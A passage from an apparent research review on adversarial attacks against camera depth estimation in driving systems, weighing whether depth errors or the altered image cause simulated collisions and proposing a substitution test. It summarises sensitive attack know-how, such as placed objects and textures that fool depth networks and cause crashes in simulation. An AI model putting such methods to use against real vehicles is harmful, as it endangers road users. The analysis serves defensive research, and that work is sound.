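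| 2.0 s | 55.0% |
| 2.5 s | 40.0% |
| 3.0 s | 43.3% |
| 3.5 s | 41.7% |

With 120 runs for each reaction time, differences of a few points could be chance. The drop between 2.0 and 2.5 s is probably real, but even a driver who reacted within a second failed to prevent nearly half of the accidents. The rules for the simulated driver may explain why reacting quickly didn't prevent more of them. If the warning depends on the attacked range, it comes late or not at all, and the driver has to rely on the other signs. A gap shorter than a car's length leaves only 1.3 s before a collision at a closing speed of 3 m/s.

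The simulations are too pessimistic in that a real driver can see the vehicle ahead and notice it getting close without a warning. But they are also too optimistic about the driver's attention. The driver in the study by Zhou and colleagues notices every anomaly within a hundredth of a second, whereas a person who has been relying on ACC for an hour may be looking elsewhere. The assumed reaction time of 2.5 s is common in road design and earlier attack studies, though Ma and colleagues assumed 1.2 s in their study of delayed warnings.

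Zhou and colleagues also asked 30 people, seated in a parked car, whether they would take control after seeing attacked images on openpilot's screen. None would have after watching videos of the attack at the strength used in the main experiments, while 80% would have after seeing a picture of the truck patch by Guo and colleagues. In the simulation, a driver sensitive enough to notice an average change of 1% in the image reduced the collision rate from 82.6% to 20.4%. But drivers normally watch the road rather than the screen, and an attack on the image data doesn't change what they see there.

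The driver and AEB can also interfere with each other. When Chen and colleagues disturbed the steering as well as the range, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents. Adding the command limits and an AEB with independent data lowered this to 51.7%. AEB had priority over the driver and could only brake, but avoiding many of these accidents required steering.

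## Whether the depth error itself causes the wrong decision

Chen and colleagues added extra metres directly to openpilot's distance output and changed nothing else, so the distance error must have caused nearly all the accidents that followed. Most attacks instead change the camera image, which several networks in a car may use.

A wrong decision has two possible explanations. One is propagation, in which the depth network outputs a wrong distance and a later stage uses it. The other is a common cause, in which the altered image causes both a wrong depth map and a separate failure in another network that never receives that map.

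Suppose an attack makes the depth map wrongly place the lead vehicle at 42 m, and the car behind fails to brake. If the detector builds its boxes from the depth map, the depth error probably caused the failure. If the detector works directly on the camera image, the pattern on the lead vehicle may have kept the detector from detecting it. The detector would then have missed the vehicle even with a perfect depth map. Hardening the depth network would help in the first case but not in the second.

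### Two failures in the same frame

When a frame has both a wrong depth map and a missed car, the depth error may have caused the miss, or the disturbance of the image may have caused both separately. More frames of the same kind don't show which explanation is right, because a stronger disturbance would probably make both failures more common. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an example without an attacker. It adds a depth network to a driving model and reports that both depth estimates and planning are less accurate in night scenes. The poor depth may have harmed the planning, but darkness also makes everything else in the image harder to recognise.

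The design of a system sometimes shows whether the depth error caused the wrong decision. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, PointPillars received only the point cloud, so the patch could affect it only through the depth map. In those by He and colleagues, the depth networks and box detectors were separate, so a scratch that disturbed both caused the two errors separately. Many detectors estimate depth internally and also use the image to recognise objects, so an attack could affect their decisions through either or both.

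### From a wrong depth to a collision

The argument that an attack on depth leads to a collision requires five claims to be true. For each claim, the table gives an observation in the running scene that would refute it.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The attack changes the obstacle's estimated depth. | The depth map still shows the lead vehicle at about 30 m. |
| The braking decision depends on that depth. | Replacing 42 m with 30 m in the depth map makes no difference to the braking. |
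| The error survives box fitting and tracking. | The depth map shows 42 m, but the tracked range stays near 30 m. |
| The error delays braking until it is too late. | The car still stops in time, or it would have crashed even with the correct depth. |
| Nothing independent overrides the decision. | The driver, or an AEB with its own radar, brakes in time. |

Many attack papers test only whether the depth changes. He et al. state that planning and control are outside their scope. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) treats a larger depth deviation as a more effective attack because it makes severe errors more likely. But a small error that grows from frame to frame can delay braking more than a large constant one.

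The decision may not depend on the predicted depth even when the software calculates one. *Lift-Attend-Splat* (2023) examines detectors that combine cameras with a laser scanner. Giving every distance the same probability, which removes the depth prediction, did not reduce detection performance, presumably because the scanner supplied the distances. An attack on the predicted depth alone would do little to such a detector, but a camera-only car has no scanner to supply distances.

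How the later stages are trained also affects how much of an error gets through them. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) compares training the perception and planning networks separately with training them together. The separately trained system passed more perception errors on to planning and control, which caused frequent abrupt manoeuvres. These tests involved no attack, and in the braking tests the vehicle ahead travelled at only 3.5 or 5 m/s.

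To judge whether braking came too late, a study needs to know which collisions braking could have prevented. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) excludes side and rear impacts from its simulations. It counts any other collision as preventable only if the need to brake arises at least

v / 6 + 0.4

seconds before contact, where v is the car's own speed in m/s. At 20 m/s this is 3.7 s. Most collisions on its test routes were not preventable by braking. The rule is too strict for the running scene, which begins 3.0 s before impact, because the car only has to lose 10 m/s. At 6 m/s² that takes 1.7 s. Still, an attack study that counts every collision may blame the depth error for some that correct depth would not have prevented.

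In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), a monitor overrides the driving system and hands control to a second system when the estimated risk gets too high. This reduced collisions with another vehicle from 48 to 5 in 160 simulated runs, again without an attack. To protect against a false distance, such a monitor would need a distance source that the attack doesn't affect.

### Ordinary objects that change the depth map

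In *π-Jack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested both the depth error and the resulting decision. They placed ordinary objects, such as a ladder, a garbage bin or a clump of grass, in a scene to change the estimated depth of something else. The objects disturb perspective cues, such as converging lines and the way textures change with distance. A computer search chose each object and its position using only the network's depth maps.

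For Monodepth2, the mean depth error on the target was 14.75 m in 500 KITTI scenes and 10.14 m in 200 real scenes. Both figures are absolute differences between the depth maps with and without the added object. The search did not control whether the target appeared nearer or farther away. Trees were affected most, with a median error of 19.68 m, compared with 11.18 m for vehicles.

When the added object was 5 to 20 m from the camera, the median error was about 20 m. At 40 m it could be as low as 3 m. The objects also caused errors in DepthHints and Manydepth, though these were about 2 and 3 m smaller on average. A training method designed to defend against patches reduced Monodepth2's error only to 12.33 m.

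Zheng and colleagues tested the objects in AWSIM, a driving simulator, with the open-source driving system Autoware controlling the car. The map covered part of Tokyo, and the traffic runs included 30 simulated road users.

| Result | With the attack | Without the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Improper lane change, no traffic | 63.4% | 0% |
| Abrupt braking, no traffic | 55.0% | 0% |
| Leaving the course and hitting an object, no traffic | 23.9% | 0% |
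| Collision with a vehicle or pedestrian, in traffic | 42.4% | 0% |

In one example, a garbage bin made a distant truck appear to be at the roadside, and the car changed lanes to avoid it. In another, a ladder made a building appear to block the road. The car braked abruptly and a vehicle behind hit it.

The rates hardly changed with speed up to 35 m/s. They fell when the object influenced the target for less than 100 ms, which is two frames in the running scene. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the perception software ran too slowly to register such brief effects. A tracker that needs several detections to confirm an obstacle would lower the rates in a similar way.

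### The simulated car used a different network

The simulated car detected objects with BEVDet, but the search had chosen the objects to fool a separate depth network. BEVDet predicts its own depth and doesn't receive the other network's depth map, so that network's errors of more than 14 m did not cause the collisions in the simulation.

The added objects must have disturbed BEVDet or a later stage in some other way. BEVDet's internal depth may have been wrong, in which case the error propagated within the detector. This could explain the truck at the roadside. The building is harder to explain by a distance error alone, because nuScenes, BEVDet's usual training data, has no building class. The detector may have mistaken the building for another kind of obstacle.

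A car might brake or change lanes because of the ladder or bin near the road itself, rather than the depth error it causes. Ruling this out would require simulation runs with the same objects placed where they don't affect the target's estimated depth. Zheng and colleagues compare the attack only with runs without it, and they don't say how many runs the percentages represent.

Zheng and colleagues also tested other networks, and the results are consistent with the objects causing both the depth errors and the other networks' errors. For a network that marked the road in the camera image, the overlap between its result and the true road fell from 0.942 to 0.867, and objects that caused larger depth errors tended to reduce the overlap more. A standard network of this type receives only the image, so the depth map can't have affected it, although Zheng and colleagues conclude that the wrong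 depth disrupted the road detection.

They also tested MonoCon, a monocular 3D detector. Its average precision fell from 91.04% to 20.3% at a required overlap of 50%, and from 72.38% to zero at 70%. This drop again did not involve the separate depth network.

### Does implicit depth make every system vulnerable?

Zheng and colleagues respond to the mismatch between the two networks by arguing that most commercial camera-based systems estimate depth somewhere, either explicitly in a depth map or implicitly inside a detector or segmentation network. They infer that all of these systems should be vulnerable to π-Jack, but they leave testing each one to others. *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks* (2025) similarly describes depth networks as either a direct source of distances or an implicit source of geometric features for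 end-to-end driving models.

This has some support. A network that places objects in space from a single image has to use cues such as perspective, which π-Jack disturbs. Networks trained on similar road scenes also plausibly learn to use these cues in similar ways. The attack affected three depth networks as well as MonoCon and the BEVDet car, even though the search had no access to the internals of any of them.

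However, some models are more vulnerable than others. Scratched lenses, for example, shifted the estimates of depth networks about four times as much on average as those of box detectors. Xie and colleagues found that detectors without an explicit depth estimate generally resisted attacks on the object's class better than depth-based ones. Some depth-based detectors did better under attacks on position, provided their depth was accurate enough. How a detector obtains depth therefore seems to affect its vulnerability a good deal.

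Even if Zheng and colleagues are right, a weakness shared by separate networks would be a common cause of their separate errors. Protecting the network that produces the depth map would therefore leave the detector exposed.

### An attack on detection and depth together

Zhang, Zhou and Yin (2025), in *BiTAA*, attacked detectors and depth networks together and measured how much an attack on one affected the other. They represented a vehicle as small coloured 3D blobs (Gaussian splatting) and altered it so that images from several viewpoints would fool both networks.

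The attack lowers the detector's confidence and shifts the estimated depth in a chosen direction by a chosen amount, with targets of up to about 10%. In the running example, the measured shifts would place the lead vehicle at roughly 33 m or 27 m, much closer to its true distance than the 42 m produced by the standard attack.

The detectors were Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and SSD, which draw 2D boxes in the image and don't estimate distance. The depth networks were Monodepth2, DPT-Large and the first version of Depth Anything. All six networks were separate and did not change during the attack. The detectors did not use the depth maps, so a depth attack could affect detection only through the image.

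The joint attack reduced the detectors' mAP from 74.68% to 15.03%, while the mean relative depth error rose only 6%, from 0.1878 to 0.1989. The 15.03% figure comes from the main results table. The paper's text gives 6.05%, but a later test of the full method gives 15.35%, so the table is more likely to be correct.

To measure transfer, Zhang and colleagues switched off one half of the attack. Each percentage below is a relative change averaged over three networks of the other type.

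| Network attacked | Effect on the other task |
|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | depth error up 13.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | depth error up 28.1% |
| SSD | depth error up 9.4% |
| DPT-Large | detection mAP down 7.5% |
| Monodepth2 | detection mAP down 1.9% |
| Depth Anything | detection mAP down 7.4% |

On average, attacks on detection models increased depth error by 17.1%, and attacks on depth models reduced detection mAP by 5.6%. The effect varied widely between pairs of models. An attack on Mask R-CNN increased Depth Anything's error by 33.7%, while an attack on Monodepth2 reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP by only 0.8%.

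Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer about three times as strongly from detection to depth as from depth to detection. This conclusion is doubtful, partly because a percentage increase in depth error isn't comparable with a percentage loss of mAP. Their comparison with earlier attacks also shows the opposite pattern. Five attacks on detection increased the depth error by an average of 0.3%, whereas three attacks on depth reduced mAP by about 21%. Which direction has stronger transfer seems to depend on the attack.

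When depth estimation and detection both fail in the same frame, that is weak evidence that one failure caused the other. In some photographs of an altered 1:30 model car, taken from several viewpoints, the car's estimated depth was wrong and the detector classified it as an umbrella, a bicycle or a sink. Neither network received the other's output, so neither failure could have caused the other.

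The 5.6% may underestimate the common cause in a real driving system. A 2D detector can recognise a car without knowing its distance, but a 3D detector needs many of the same cues as a depth network. This could be one reason π-Jack damaged MonoCon so badly.

### Recent attacks on whole driving systems

Some newer studies also test what happens after depth estimation. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025) covered a vehicle with a texture that makes a system using a pair of cameras estimate the vehicle's parts to be at the depth of the nearby background. They report missed obstacles and faulty path planning in a full driving system.

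The attack scored between 0.62 and 0.76 for system-level effects with five stereo networks. Two earlier attacks scored at most 0.17, and both the unaltered vehicle and a random texture scored 0. The random texture's score shows that an unusual paint job alone was not enough to cause these effects. But an optimised texture can also disturb other networks that use the image, so the score doesn't show whether the depth error caused the system-level effects or the texture caused both.

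End-to-end driving models are harder to assess because they may have no separate depth output. In *AD²* (2026), Sahu, Hazra and colleagues attacked such models in the CARLA simulator, where each driving action changes the images that follow. They blurred the images with sound waves, distorted them with electromagnetic interference or added ghost objects. None of these attacks was specific to depth. The researchers note that very little research has tested end-to-end models under attack while the models are driving.

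*UniAda* (2026) attacks steering and acceleration directly. On three driving models, it caused steering errors 2.9° to 8.6° larger than the closest competing attack did. An attack on the final commands can succeed without changing any internal depth estimate, so we can learn little about depth from these results.

### The substitution test

Swapping the depth and the image independently is the most direct way to separate the two explanations. In the running scene, this test has four versions.

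| Image given to the detector | Depth given to the detector | What a failure to brake would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | The system fails even without an attack. |
| Clean | Attacked | The depth error alone is enough. |
| Attacked | Clean | The altered image causes a failure without the depth error. |
| Attacked | Attacked | The complete attack works, but the cause is unknown. |

Suppose the complete attack prevents braking in 60 of 100 runs and the system never fails without it. If attacked depth with a clean image causes 55 failures and clean depth with an attacked image causes 5, most of the harm comes from the depth error propagating to the braking decision. If the numbers are reversed, the attacked image is a common cause of the depth error and most of the braking failures. If each causes only 5, most failures require both, perhaps because the software can handle a wrong distance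 or a weak detection but not both at once.

A simulator makes the swap fairly simple, because it can render every moment with and without the attack. The software has to repeat the swap in every frame, since the car's movement changes the next image. In a π-Jack test, the clean depth should replace only the target's depth, because otherwise the pixels that show the added ladder would receive the depth of whatever is behind it.

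For BEVDet, researchers would have to make the swap inside the network, where it assigns probabilities to different distances. openpilot has no separate depth map to replace. Researchers can change its final distance estimate, as Chen and colleagues did, but this doesn't show how an altered image disturbs the network's other outputs.

The test pairs a clean image of a car at 30 m with a depth of 42 m, and this unusual mismatch might itself confuse the detector. A control could pair the clean image with the correct depth map of a slightly different scene to measure how much the mismatch alone affects detection.

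No published study appears to have run the complete test for an attack on monocular depth, although several have done parts of the swap without an attack.

### Replacing learned depth with true or random depth

*BEVDepth* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2022) came closest to testing whether the depth error itself causes the wrong decision. It replaced the learned depth in a detector much like BEVDet with true or random values. The table shows the results on nuScenes.

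| Depth used by the detector | mAP | Mean position error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 28.2% | 0.77 m |
| Random, spread over several distances | 24.5% | 0.84 m |
| Random, one distance per pixel | 17.6% | 0.92 m |
| True | 47.0% | 0.39 m |

Using true depth raised mAP by almost 19 points, so better depth helps. But using random depth spread over several distances lowered mAP by less than 4 points. Li and colleagues explain that the detector can still work as long as the correct distance receives some probability. So if an attack moves only part of the probability to 42 m, the detector may still find the lead vehicle in the right place.

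The random values were the same during training and testing, so the detector could learn to work around them. A detector that has learned to rely on its depth estimate may lose much more accuracy when an attack suddenly changes that estimate.

Li and colleagues also found that the learned depth was poor. The mean error over all the pixels on the objects was about three times the true distance, or 91 m for a car 30 m away. At the best pixel on each object, the error was 38%, or about 11 m for the same car. They conclude that the detector relies on the few regions where its depth is reasonably accurate. An attack on those regions could do serious damage without changing the average much, while large errors elsewhere might raise the average but have little effect on detection. The mean depth error that π-Jack maximises is therefore a poor guide to how an attack affects a BEVDet-type detector.

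*Are we Missing Confidence in Pseudo-LiDAR Methods for Monocular 3D Object Detection?* (2020) replaced individual outputs of monocular 3D detectors with the true values. For M3D-RPN, correct depth brought by far the largest improvement, while correct rotation raised average precision for moderately difficult cars only from 10.36% to 11.78%. The depth gain partly reflects the strict overlap test, so it doesn't show that the same depth error would change a braking decision.

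### Errors added after perception

*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) leaves the image alone and changes the perception outputs that the planner receives. Its search found errors that made a simulated car fail, even though they looked harmless by the usual perception measures. This resembles the half of the substitution test that combines attacked depth with a clean image. But the search chose errors for their effect on the planner, and an attacker who can only alter the scene may be unable to produce them.

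*EMPERROR* (2024) tests a planner with more realistic errors, generated by a model trained to imitate a real detector's mistakes. If researchers trained such a model on a detector's mistakes under attack, they could test whether those mistakes alone are enough to cause a collision. They would still need the original depth maps to find out whether a depth error caused those mistakes.

In an end-to-end model with separate internal modules, researchers can change the input to each module. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) adds noise at the inputs of the perception, prediction and planning modules to make the whole model more robust. Researchers could use the same access for a substitution test, replacing the noise with values recorded from an attacked run. If no module outputs depth, however, the test could show which module passed on the error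 but not whether the error was in distance.
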